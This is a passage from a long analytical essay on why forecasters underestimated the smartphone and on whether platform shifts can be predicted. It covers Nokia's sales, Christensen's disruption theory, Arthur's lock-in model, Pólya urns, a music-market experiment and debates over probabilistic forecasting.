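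At least one forecast of a winner was nearly right. Strategy Analytics predicted in January 2001 that Samsung would replace Ericsson among the top three handset makers that year. Samsung did overtake Ericsson but finished fourth, just behind Siemens. It reached third place in 2002.

### Why rising sales were misleading

Forecasters in 2009 had good reason to rate Nokia and BlackBerry highly, because both were selling more smartphones than they had before the iPhone. The table's figures are from Gartner, except the 2012 figure for Symbian, which is from IDC.

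| Year | Symbian phones sold | Symbian share | BlackBerrys sold | BlackBerry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 78 million | 64% | 12 million | 10% |
| 2008 | 73 million | 52% | 23 million | 17% |
| 2009 | 81 million | 47% | 34 million | 20% |
| 2010 | 112 million | 38% | 47 million | 16% |
| 2012 | 24 million | 3% | 34 million | 5% |

Between 2009 and 2010, Symbian's share of the market fell by a fifth, but the market grew by 72%, so Symbian sales rose by 38%. Nokia's managers could therefore truthfully report their best year ever for smartphones just before sales collapsed.

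Sales are a lagging indicator of what customers want. Customers on two-year contracts may want a different phone long before they buy it, and others can't switch until the rival product reaches their country. The iPhone went on sale only in the United States at first, and Evans says that Apple needed about two years to fix its early faults and distribute it widely. The first Android phones were only starting to appear. During that period, Nokia and BlackBerry would have sold well whether or not the iPhone was a serious threat, so their sales were weak evidence either way.

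Market share was an earlier warning sign for Nokia, but not for BlackBerry, whose share rose until 2009. An observer would have needed evidence beyond sales figures, such as which phones people used to browse the web or which system programmers wanted to write for. Evans points out that most American buyers could not get Nokia's better phones, so Apple's managers had a lower opinion of the competition than Europeans did. He also thinks Nokia's software had been getting worse for some time, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

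Nokia may have collapsed faster than it had to. It announced the end of Symbian in February 2011, but its first Windows phones did not go on sale until that autumn, so for most of a year it was trying to sell smartphones it had publicly said it would abandon.

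## Why did informed people miss the scale and effects of the smartphone?

The people who misjudged the smartphone included telephone executives, research firms that tracked the phone market, and the Harvard professor best known for explaining how new products displace old ones. Writers have since proposed several explanations, each of which fits at least one well-documented case. Most explain only one kind of mistake, such as leaving the device off a list or expecting the wrong companies to win.

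### Asking about the old technology

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), published by RAND, is also a useful record of what well-informed people left out. About one in six of the forecasts that included a date came true. Gordon and Helmer sent four rounds of questionnaires to panels on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Eighty-two people answered at least one questionnaire, and about half of them worked for RAND or advised it.

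The automation panel's final list of 25 developments included automatic libraries, machines for looking up legal information, language translators, teaching machines, automated interpretation of medical symptoms, a direct link between shops and banks, and newspapers printed at home by facsimile machine. A phone now does at least part of each of these jobs, but the panel listed them as separate systems.

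Evans notes in *Asking the wrong questions* that the lists contain no general-purpose computing, no internet and no mobile phones. He thinks the experts did not understand that computers and software would become a universal platform for building everything else. They also got the order wrong. The panel's middle estimate for a machine that could score above 150 on an IQ test was 1990, while Evans reads its chart as putting the home newspaper at around 2020.

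It is slightly harsh to say that the study missed the internet, because the science panel expected a central data store that many people could search, and the space panel expected a worldwide satellite communication system by about 1968. The gaps are also partly a result of the study's design. None of the six panels covered telephones or consumer goods, and Gordon and Helmer wrote that a study like theirs "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected". We can't tell what the panelists would have said if someone had asked them about the future of the telephone.

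Informed people might still have expected the new technology to fit into the existing telephone business. Evans describes a 1990 report from TeleGeography, a firm that studies international phone traffic. The firm's analysts correctly expected households to have computers, connect them to a network and send data across borders. They concluded that international call volumes would rise, and that the new traffic would have to fit the rules by which state telephone monopolies charged each other for voice calls. International calling did grow for most of the next 25 years, but mainly because calls became cheaper and more people had phones. The data from home computers went over the internet, which now carries many phone calls too.

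The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg observed in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996) that people tend to see a new technology as a supplement that makes up for some weakness in the existing one. In the 1830s they thought of railways as feeders for canals, useful where the ground was too steep for a canal. Alexander Graham Bell titled his telephone patent "Improvements in Telegraphy". In 1915 the chief engineer of the New York Telephone Company said that the wireless telephone would mainly reach places where nobody could string wires. Eighty years later, Shosteck still expected poorer countries to use radio links mostly as a substitute for fixed lines.

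But this explanation fits the early forecasts better than the later ones. By 1995 a bestseller by Gates had described a single pocket device that did most of the jobs on RAND's list, so the idea was widely available. The old framing lasted longer inside the phone industry, where investors kept asking which new service would pay for 3G.

### Judging the first version

The first iPhone was not a very good phone. Digitopoly's *Why the iPhone confounds disruption theorists* (2015) notes that it did worse than its rivals on the things Nokia's and BlackBerry's customers cared about, and that it had no physical keyboard, the main attraction of a BlackBerry. It also lacked several features that buyers would soon take for granted. By making smartphones fashionable, the iPhone even increased BlackBerry's sales for a while.

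| Missing from the iPhone in June 2007 | When Apple added it |
|---|---|
| Apps from other companies | July 2008 |
| 3G | July 2008 |
| Satellite positioning | July 2008 |
| Copy and paste | June 2009 |
| Video recording | June 2009 |
| A front camera | June 2010 |

Rosenberg argues that most new technologies arrive in a primitive state, and that forecasters go wrong by not anticipating the improvements. In 1940 a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences judged gas turbines impractical for aircraft because they would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with just over one pound for a piston engine. Within a year the British were running a gas turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

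Rosenberg defends Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, who saw little market for computers in the late 1940s. The computer of the time had 18,000 vacuum tubes, filled a room more than 100 feet long and was bound to be unreliable. Watson may have been right about how many people would want that machine.

The weakness of the first iPhone can explain why people dismissed it in 2007, but it can't explain the forecasts of September 2010. By then every item in the table was on sale, yet Gartner and IDC still expected Symbian to lead the market in 2014.

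### Christensen and the wrong rival

Clayton Christensen's prediction about the iPhone deserves more attention than most of the famous ones because he derived it from a theory and later explained what he thought had gone wrong. His theory distinguishes sustaining from disruptive innovations. A sustaining innovation makes a good product better for an industry's existing customers. A disruptive innovation first serves customers the leading firms ignore, often as a cheaper and worse product, and then improves until mainstream customers want it. The leading firms tend to neglect disruptive products until it is too late, but they fight hard against sustaining ones. *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015) reports that in Christensen's study of disk drive makers, only 6% of newcomers with a sustaining product succeeded.

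In June 2007 Christensen told an interviewer that the iPhone was a sustaining technology relative to Nokia, and that existing phone makers had strong reasons to beat it. He therefore thought its chances of success were "limited" (*Clayton Christensen's Innovator's Dilemma says iPhone will fail*, 2007). If he meant something like 6%, the iPhone's success doesn't prove him wrong, since events with a 6% chance sometimes happen. It is also unclear how much the history of disk drives, which computer makers bought as components, applies to phones.

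Seven years later Christensen told another interviewer, "What I missed is that the smartphone was competing against the laptop disruptively" (*Christensen responds to New Yorker* (2014)). He had seen the iPhone as "a fancy cell phone", according to a summary from *The New Yorker* quoted in *What the iPhone wrought* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2012). According to the 2015 article, Apple made the iPhone more like a personal computer by connecting app developers with phone users, and this let the iPhone replace the laptop as many people's usual way of going online.

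This partly explains why people underestimated the smartphone's scale. Someone who compares the iPhone only with other phones will ask, as Ballmer did, what share of phone sales it could take, and won't count the hours people would stop spending on PCs.

The idea that the iPhone mainly disrupted the laptop doesn't explain what happened to Nokia, though. Christensen's theory predicted that the incumbents would fight back and probably win, and they lost badly. If the laptop had been the main product disrupted, we might expect laptop makers to have suffered most, but worldwide PC sales fell by only about a quarter between 2011 and 2018, while Symbian disappeared. Christensen had expected a better phone aimed at the incumbents' own customers to fail, but the 2015 article accepts that the first iPhone was aimed at them and probably succeeded because it was better.

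Stratechery's *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong* offers a different explanation. Much of Christensen's evidence came from products that businesses buy. Corporate buyers compare specifications and prices, and often don't use the product themselves. Consumers also pay for how pleasant a product is to use, which is hard to measure, and they rarely feel that a phone is more pleasant than they need. A cheaper phone can therefore match the specifications of a more expensive one and still not be good enough for them.

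This fits Apple well, but the record since then is more mixed than Stratechery expected. In 2012 Christensen worried that Android phones from many makers would do to the iPhone what PCs had done to the Macintosh. He was right about units, since Android phones outsold iPhones about five to one by 2015, but Apple kept most of the profit. Part of what he said in 2007 was also right. He argued that music on phones was worse than on an iPod but would become good enough to replace it, and iPod sales began to fall about two years later.

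### Temporary solutions

Evans calls pocket organisers and Japanese internet phones "bridges". Both worked, in that some people bought them and used them daily. Evans admits that in 1999 or 2001 the Japanese model was the only way to do mobile internet, and that it looked pretty good. A forecaster who extrapolated from it would have expected phone operators around the world to decide what phones could do and collect a share of whatever people bought on them.

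Designs of this kind usually work around some limitation. DoCoMo's i-mode used small, simple pages because networks were slow and data was expensive. Pocket organisers swapped files with a desktop computer by cable because most had no mobile connection. In about 2004 Evans heard a senior Motorola executive explain that it was difficult to put a hard disk in a phone, because people would accept an iPod breaking when they dropped it, but not a phone. Apple was already moving to flash memory, which removed the problem because it has no moving parts.

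A forecaster could therefore ask which shortage a product depends on and how soon it will end. But some products that seem temporary turn out to be permanent. Gates expected people to enter text by speech or handwriting, so he would presumably have called the on-screen keyboard temporary.

The Japanese phones also had a business model much like the smartphone's. DoCoMo, which ran their app store, decided what to allow and took a 9% cut. Apple's App Store works in much the same way, though its standard commission was 30%. Somebody who studied DoCoMo's i-mode service in 2001 could have learned a lot about how smartphone companies would make money and still been wrong about which companies would succeed. This explanation therefore accounts mainly for errors about which companies would win. Japan's phones gave no reason to expect low usage, since tens of millions of people were already paying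 for the service.

### Complements that did not exist yet

The patent lawyers at Bell Labs at first refused to patent the laser because, they said, light waves had never been important to communications. Rosenberg uses the case to show that the impact of one invention may depend on another that doesn't exist yet. A laser is little use to a telephone company without a glass fibre to carry the light, and when the first lasers appeared in the early 1960s, fibres were not good enough for telephone calls.

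The best transatlantic telephone cable in 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once. The first fibre-optic one, in 1988, could carry 40,000, and the cables of the early 1990s could carry nearly 1.5 million. To predict this growth, the lawyers would have needed to forecast optical fibre as well as the laser. Rosenberg mentions a very good book on the telecommunications industry, published in 1981, that does not discuss fibre optics.

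The smartphone needed several such complements, and each had its own history.

- **Data prices.** DoCoMo originally charged i-mode users 0.3 yen for every 128 bytes, which comes to about 2,500 yen, or roughly $20, per megabyte. At that price, a single photo from a modern phone would cost tens of dollars to send. AT&T's cheapest iPhone plan in 2007 cost $60 a month and included unlimited data.
- **Maps.** Until May 2000 the American government deliberately blurred the satellite positioning signal available to civilians, so a receiver could be wrong by up to 100 metres. That is too inaccurate to guide a driver through a city.
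- **Cameras.** The Japanese camera phone that Evans bought in 2001 took pictures of 120 by 160 pixels. A 12-megapixel phone camera records about 600 times as many.
- **Apps.** A programmer who wanted to sell a phone app before 2008 often had to deal with many operators and many incompatible handsets.

Forecasters knew about some of these obstacles, and a cost trend would have helped them predict the cameras. Data prices and the positioning signal depended on decisions by a few companies and one government, which forecasters could not have predicted from any trend.

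Nokia's N95, which went on sale a few months before the iPhone, is a useful check on this explanation. It had 3G, satellite positioning, a 5-megapixel camera and the ability to install apps. These specifications covered most of the complements, but the N95 didn't change how most people used the internet. It lacked features that are harder to list on a specification sheet, such as a browser that was pleasant to use and an easy way to find and pay for apps.

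Organisations also need time to adapt. Rosenberg notes that only 25% of American factories used electric power in 1910, almost thirty years after the first generating stations, and the share had reached 75% by 1930. Owners had to redesign whole buildings to benefit, and many waited until the old ones wore out. Taxi companies and banks had less to rebuild, but they did not start until their customers had smartphones.

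Missing complements seem to best explain why forecasters underestimated the smartphone's effects, since much of the value came from businesses that nobody had started yet. They explain little about the low mobile phone subscriber forecasts of the early 1980s, when the product was just a phone call and the main obstacle was a handset that cost thousands of dollars.

### Habits that people assumed would last

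In 1946 Evans's grandfather, a science fiction writer, published a story about a worldwide network of home terminals that answered people's questions, but in the 1950s he could not imagine why his daughter wanted a job. Evans adds that in the science fiction of the period, rocket pilots are all men and passengers queue for paper tickets to other planets.

The story is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post about old predictions, points out that pulp magazines printed so much science fiction that we can find a story to match almost any later invention. The mistake about women's work is more informative, because so many writers made it at the same time.

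Early radio provides a closer parallel to the phone. Marconi, who invented it, imagined steamship companies, newspapers and navies using it to exchange private messages. When somebody proposed broadcasting to the public, a future leader of the industry could think of only one regular use for it, Sunday sermons, because he believed that one person regularly addressed a mass audience on no other occasion. That was a fair description of life at the time, but radio created many more such occasions.

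Phones changed some habits just as much. About 2% of heterosexual American couples who met in 1995 met online, compared with about 39% of those who met in 2017. Researchers could have asked people in 1995 whether they would look for a partner online, but most would have pictured a desktop computer and a small group of other users, so even honest answers would have been little use for forecasting.

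It is hard to say how much this explains, because few people in the 1990s wrote down which habits they expected to last. *Futurism's Track Record* gives its author's impression that past futurists were fairly good at judging what would be technically possible but showed little ability to predict social consequences or which products would be popular. Wise's comparison of predictions from 1890 to 1940 also found that those about effects were less accurate. Both are consistent with the idea that forecasters imagine new technology in an otherwise unchanged society, but neither shows that this caused the errors.

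### Doubters are usually right

Rosenberg begins by saying that the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail. He deliberately chose only important successes as his examples, and he calls the evidence "anecdotal". A similar paper about failures would be just as easy to write. Concorde flew beautifully but cost British and French taxpayers several billion dollars. Technology companies have also promoted 3D television, interactive television and the Segway scooter as the start of something big.

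The metaverse is a recent example of a technology forecast with a specific date. In October 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta and said its future was in shared virtual worlds. The following February, Gartner (2022) predicted that by 2026 a quarter of all people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse for work, shopping, education, social life or entertainment. It defined the metaverse broadly, as a persistent, shared virtual space accessible from any device, including a tablet. It also expected separate activities to move into a single environment, with an economy based on digital currencies and tokens.

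A quarter of the world's population is about 2.1 billion people. Roblox, a collection of online worlds and one of the largest services that might qualify, had about 150 million daily users in the autumn of 2025, which is less than 2% of the world's population even if all of them stayed for an hour. The forecast would require about fourteen services of that size with no users in common, and no such group of services exists.

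Gartner's forecast was wrong by a wide margin on any reading that required a real change. Counting every video game might bring the total much closer to a quarter, since more than 3 billion people play games at least occasionally. But most of them were already playing in 2022, so on that reading the forecast would have been nearly true on the day Gartner published it.

Gartner also predicted that 30% of the world's organisations would have products and services "ready for metaverse" by 2026. Nobody can score this forecast, because companies could describe almost any product as ready. Gartner gave better advice when it warned clients against investing heavily in any particular metaverse. Meta's virtual and augmented reality division lost more than $70 billion between 2021 and 2025, though some of that money went into smart glasses, which have sold better.

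In early 2007 the pocket computer had a similar record. Apple had launched the Newton, a handheld organiser, in 1993 and cancelled it in 1998. European operators had spent heavily on 3G and seen little return. Someone who had bet against every pocket computer since 1993 would have been right nearly every time, and would have had good reason to bet against the next one.

The explanations in this section may describe how sceptics think, but they don't help forecasters much in telling when sceptics are wrong, because they fit mistaken and correct dismissals equally well. Supporters of the metaverse can say that critics are judging a clumsy first headset, comparing it with the wrong rival, ignoring complements that don't exist yet and assuming that habits won't change. All of this was true of people who dismissed the smartphone, but it would also be true of people who correctly dismissed 3D television.

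An investor may also care more about profit than about being right most of the time. Suppose ten companies each propose a new platform, backing each one costs $1 million, and the only one that succeeds returns $20 million. An investor who turns them all down is right nine times out of ten but misses the $10 million profit from backing all ten. An employee choosing one company to join faces the same odds but cannot spread the risk, and should probably listen to the sceptics.

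### Why the past looks predictable

Once we know how something turned out, we tend to think it was more likely than it seemed at the time. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), measured it by giving students a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the account. Others also read a final sentence stating the outcome, which differed between groups and was false for most of them. All the students then estimated how likely each possible outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

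| Outcome | Average estimate, students told no outcome | Average estimate, students told this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff ran 24 such comparisons across several events, and the estimate rose in every one, by an average of about 11 percentage points. The students also changed their minds about which facts mattered. Those who believed the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution after defeats. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but they still overestimated what they would have known.

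Later attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists two failures, in 2024 and 2025, and one success, a 2021 study of 890 participants that found a clear effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. Hundreds of other papers have studied the bias using many different tasks, so it is probably real, but the exact figures in the table may not be reliable.

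Some upward revision is also reasonable. Suppose that in 2001 you gave equal weight to two views of the pocket computer, one giving it an 80% chance of success and the other 20%, for an overall estimate of 50%. When it succeeds, the optimistic view becomes four times as credible as the other, and your estimate of the original chance rises to 68%. The bias is revising further than this, or forgetting that you ever gave the second view any weight.

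In 2001, Evans showed his clients an iPod. He also acquired two Japanese phones that year, and they looked at least as much like the future. In hindsight the iPod seems an obvious clue to the smartphone, but if DoCoMo had won, we would be telling the story of the Japanese phones, and some people would fondly remember the iPod as an expensive toy.

Lists of famous bad predictions exaggerate how often informed people are wrong, because they usually leave out correct predictions, such as that 3D television would fail. If 1,000 commentators write about a new product and 95% of them judge it correctly, the other 50 still provide more than enough wrong predictions for an amusing article.

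These lists may also overstate how common doubt was at the time. Ballmer and Dvorak are easy to quote because they were so definite, but they may have been in the minority even then. MarketingProfs' *iPhone Debut Rivals Harry Potter Mania*, a business article from the time of the launch, places its author with "the majority who believe the iPhone will be a big winner" and names Innosight, Christensen's consulting company, among those who disagreed. That is only one writer's impression of the majority, but most of the experts Pew surveyed a few months later also expected the phone to become the world's main way of going online.

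## Can the outcome of a platform shift be predicted in principle?

Better methods would have corrected some of the mistakes about the smartphone. The 1993 forecast of American subscribers, for instance, was lower than a simple extension of the trend. But several writers have argued that parts of the future are unpredictable in principle. Their arguments work well for what will be invented and who will win a close contest, but are much weaker for how large or concentrated a market will become.

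### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against theories, such as Marxism, that claimed to have found laws by which history must unfold. The core of his argument, which naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes from the preface, has three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
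2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the course of history.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Popper defends it by saying that we can't "anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If an engineer in 1990 had been able to write down exactly how a good touchscreen phone would work, that knowledge would have existed in 1990. Popper accepted that this was not a full proof. In 1982 he published a longer proof, which concludes that no predictor, whether a scientist or a machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

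Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what nobody knows yet, then nobody knows it now, but this doesn't tell us how much of it there will be. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells students they will get some exam questions wrong because they can't know the answers they don't know. The students might still know every answer. The article accepts that unexpected discoveries will probably keep shaping history, but that is a judgment from experience, not logic.

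Popper's claim was narrower than people sometimes suggest. He wrote that his argument excludes predictions only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome. He also had no objection to conditional predictions, which say that one thing will happen if another does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought long-range unconditional predictions work only for systems that are isolated, stationary and repetitive. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system meets these conditions, but society does not.

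A forecaster in 1995 could therefore have said a lot about phones without inventing anything. People got lost, queued at banks and missed each other at railway stations, so the need for a connected pocket device was visible. Chips were getting cheaper at a measurable rate. Popper would add that a trend, unlike a law, can stop when conditions change, but a forecaster can allow for this with a range of error, as Farmer and Lafond did. Physical limits were also known. Claude Shannon's 1948 formula gives the maximum rate at which a radio channel can carry data for a given bandwidth and level of noise, so an operator could have calculated that video for everyone would need more spectrum, masts or antennas.

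Popper's argument applies best to forecasts of a technology's effects. A forecaster could not have listed the businesses that would depend on the smartphone without first thinking of them, and anyone who did so in detail would have partly invented them. The argument applies less to the early subscriber forecasts, since phone calls already existed, and it doesn't apply to secrets, which someone already knows. By 2006 Apple's engineers knew a good deal about the iPhone, and outsiders failed to predict it partly because Apple had not told them.

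### Arthur's model of competing technologies

Even once the rival products exist, it can be impossible to predict which will win. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, showed this for technologies with increasing returns, meaning that they become more valuable as more people adopt them. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of railway gauges. A gauge is more useful to a railway when connecting lines use it too.

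In Arthur's model, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half the buyers, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. Each buyer takes whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment, which depends partly on how many earlier buyers chose A (*n*A) and how many chose B (*n*B).

| Type of buyer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R | *a*R + *r* × *n*A | *b*R + *r* × *n*B |
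| S | *a*S + *s* × *n*A | *b*S + *s* × *n*B |

An R buyer switches from A to B when B's lead reaches (*a*R − *b*R)/*r*. Suppose that R buyers value A 30 points above B before anyone has bought either, and that each earlier buyer of a product adds one point to its value. R buyers will switch to B when it is 30 buyers ahead. If S buyers prefer B by only 10 points, they will switch to A when it is 10 buyers ahead.

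Until A is 10 ahead or B is 30 ahead, everyone buys their natural favourite, and A's lead goes up or down by one at random, depending on who arrives next. After that, all buyers choose the leading technology, which Arthur calls lock-in. By the standard result for a random walk between two barriers, A wins with probability 30/(10 + 30), or 75%, and lock-in comes after 10 × 30 = 300 buyers on average.

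An observer who knows everything except the order of arrival can be sure that one technology will take the market, but has at most a 75% chance of predicting which one. This is path dependence, in which small early events decide the outcome because later events reinforce them.

The outcome is unpredictable because of increasing returns. If each technology became less attractive as more people used it, as hydroelectric power does once builders have taken the best dam sites, any lead would tend to shrink. In Arthur's example, each technology would settle at half the market, whatever order the adopters arrived in.

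Arthur also gives a historical case, the direction of clock hands, in which neither option was better. The hands of some early clocks, including one in Florence cathedral, turned anticlockwise. Makers dropped that convention after about 1550. A forecaster in 1450 could reasonably have expected clockmakers to settle on one direction eventually, without knowing which.

### What an urn can teach a forecaster

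A simpler model, called a Pólya urn, starts with one red and one black ball in an urn. You draw a ball at random, return it with another of the same colour, and repeat this many times.

After two draws there are three possible results. The chance of two reds is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the chance of two blacks is the same, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. Mailler (2023), in *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn*, shows that this pattern continues. Any particular order of *n* draws with *k* reds has probability

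*k*! (*n* − *k*)! / (*n* + 1)!

and there are *n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives 1/(*n* + 1), whatever *k* is. After 99 draws, for example, red is exactly as likely to have been drawn 3 times as 50 times. In the long run the share of red balls settles down, and every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

The urn is unpredictable only at first, as the next table shows. Its last column follows from Mailler's formula for other starting numbers.

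| Red balls | Black balls | Red's current share | Chance that red ends with a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 3 | 2 | 60% | 69% |
| 5 | 1 | 83% | 97% |
| 30 | 20 | 60% | 92% |

A 60% share is a much better guide to the eventual outcome with fifty balls in the urn than with five. *A note on Polya urns* (2025) proves that an early leader may never lose the lead. In this urn, the colour of the first ball drawn has a 50% chance of staying ahead for ever. If red stayed ahead, somebody looking back could easily conclude, wrongly, that it was the better colour.

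The Pólya urn doesn't explain why markets become concentrated. Since all final shares are equally likely, there is a 60% chance that both colours end up with between 20% and 80%. Concentration requires stronger reinforcement. Suppose the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls. With three reds and one black, the chance of another red is then 90% instead of 75%, and eventually every draw is the same colour. Phone software may work a little like this, because a small company that can afford to write for only one system will usually pick the largest. A system with 60% of the users may therefore attract well over 60% of new apps.

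### Why forecasters should have expected fewer phone systems

Forecasters had good reason to expect phone software to become concentrated. Windows ran on more than nine in ten PCs, and technology companies knew the theory. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* quotes Eric Schmidt, then of Sun Microsystems, as saying, "We launched Java based on Arthur's ideas." Schmidt was later chief executive of Google when it launched Android. Concentration was likely but not certain. Sony, Nintendo and Microsoft have shared the games console market for over twenty years, although each has games that don't run on the others' machines.

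The research firms still predicted a fairly even split. This table shows the combined share of the two largest systems in the forecasts described earlier.

| Forecast | Top two systems, forecast | Top two systems, outturn |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner in 2009, for 2012 | 54% | 85% |
| Gartner in 2011, for 2015 | 68% | 97% |
| IDC in 2011, for 2015 | 66% | 97% |

The forecasters may have expected more concentration than these numbers suggest. If two systems each have an even chance of taking 90% of the market, with the other getting 10%, the average forecast for each is 50%, even though the forecaster doesn't expect an even split. Gartner would have needed to publish probabilities, rather than a single list of shares, to express the belief that one system would dominate but that it was too early to say which.

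Android and the iPhone both survived, which the basic version of Arthur's model excludes. Arthur noted that rivals can share a market if the benefits of extra users level off. That seems to have happened with phones, since a system with two million apps is not much more useful than one with a million.

Nokia is a harder case for the theory. Symbian had 64% of smartphone sales in 2007, when the market was already over 100 million phones a year. Under the urn model, its victory was practically certain, but five years later it had about 3%. Buyers in Arthur's model never change their choice, whereas phone buyers choose again every two or three years. The model also leaves out the arrival of a new and better product. Few Symbian owners had apps they would miss, so Symbian's lead gave it little protection when touchscreen phones with app stores arrived. Increasing returns make the winner hard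 to predict early in a contest and easy to predict later on, but we can't use them to predict when a new contest will start.

Arthur also assumed that nobody owned the technologies or could set their price, but Google gave Android away to handset makers. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, found that expectations can make lock-in worse, because people avoid a technology that they think others will abandon. Nokia's announcement in 2011 gave Symbian's customers and programmers good reason to expect that others would abandon it.

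### The music market experiment

History happens only once, so we can't check whether Symbian would have won in most versions of 2007. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got round this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running several histories side by side. They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked.

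The researchers ran two experiments. In each, they put about 1,400 people in an independent group who saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest at random among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, who could also see how often others in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. In the first experiment the songs appeared in a shuffled grid, and in the second, people in the worlds saw a list with the most popular song at the top.

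Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, report that participants were more likely to listen to songs that were popular with others. In the first experiment, they had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song and a 7% chance of listening to one of average popularity. When the songs were shown in a ranked list, the chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

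Success became more unequal as a result. The Gini coefficient is 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one song gets them all. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the worlds of the first experiment and from 0.45 to 0.56 across those of the second, and it was lower in the independent groups.

Different songs also became hits in different worlds. Duncan Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which came 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the top five for quality, as measured by its popularity in the independent group, had only about a 50% chance of reaching the top five in a given world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible, and success was harder to predict than failure.

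Each world had only about 20 downloads per song, so some variation would have occurred even if people had ignored each other. Salganik and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly splitting the independent group into random halves and comparing them. Songs' market shares differed significantly more between the worlds than between those halves.

Salganik and Watts repeated the ranked-list design with 2,930 participants who were older and more international. Inequality was similar, but the favourites changed. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds, but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. The earlier change from a grid to a ranked list had sharply increased inequality but barely changed the songs' average ranks (a correlation of 0.93). The proportion of women also rose between those two designs, from 36% to 74%, so the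 comparison is not clean. It still suggests that a forecaster can tell how concentrated a market will be from how people find products, but needs to know about tastes, and be lucky, to name the winners.

False popularity can also become real. *Leading the Herd Astray*, an experiment with 12,207 participants, reversed a popularity ranking of songs partway through. Most of the falsely promoted songs became more popular, though the very best songs eventually recovered.

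Phones differ from free songs in ways that could make luck matter less. A phone costs hundreds of dollars, so people compare models carefully, and Nokia's early Windows phones did badly despite heavy advertising. But a phone system, unlike a song, becomes more useful when other people choose it, which could make luck matter more. The experiment shows that social influence alone can make winners unpredictable, but it doesn't show how much of Android's success was luck.

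### Should anyone put a probability on it?

If chance partly decides the winner, a forecaster can give probabilities, as Arthur's observer does, but some economists think this is a mistake outside simple models. In 1921 Frank Knight distinguished risk, where we can know the odds, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where we can't. John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, revived the distinction in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). According to Blueprint's *Revisiting subjective probabilities*, they accept probabilities in "small worlds" with solvable puzzles, but not in the large, unknowable world where businesses and governments make most of their important decisions. There, they recommend asking what is going on, comparing different accounts of it, and choosing a plan that would work tolerably well in many futures.

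The psychologist Philip Tetlock, by contrast, thinks forecasters should state probabilities because nobody can score a phrase like "a serious possibility". In the forecasting tournaments he helped to run, the best teams beat intelligence analysts, according to *The madness of Mervyn King's uncertainty* (Chivers, 2020), a review of Kay and King's book in UnHerd. Chivers complains that the book mentions this work only to dismiss it. Kay and King argue that tournaments use well-defined questions with clear answers, such as whether a prime minister will leave office by a certain date, and that the most important questions are rarely like that.

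Kay and King disagree with Tetlock about the estimates Barack Obama received before he sent troops to a house in Abbottabad in 2011. His advisers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was inside at anything from about 40% to 95%, and Obama concluded that it was roughly fifty-fifty. Kay and King think such numbers hid the fact that nobody knew. Tetlock thinks the estimates contained real information, and that averaging them would have given a better answer than fifty-fifty. Cassam, in *John Kay and Mervyn King*, recommends reading Kay and King's treatment of the raid alongside Obama's own account.

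Whether a platform shift can be predicted depends largely on whether someone can write a clear question about something that doesn't exist yet. This is sometimes possible. In 2001 a forecaster could have asked, "Will most smartphones sold in 2015 run software from a company that doesn't make phone software today?" The answer turned out to be yes. Forecasters could have estimated the probability without knowing about Android, with some guidance from past cases such as IBM's loss of control over the PC, but someone would first have had to think of the question.

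Scoring forecasts is less useful when events are rare. Over 100 questions, a forecaster who always says 1% expects one event, and one who always says 2% expects two. Even if 1% is correct, two or more events will happen about a quarter of the time, so it would take far more questions to tell who is better. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, add that doing well on yes-or-no questions doesn't show that a forecaster can judge extreme outcomes. AT&T could have correctly predicted that the United States would have over a million mobile subscribers in 2000 and still been wrong about the number by a factor of a hundred.

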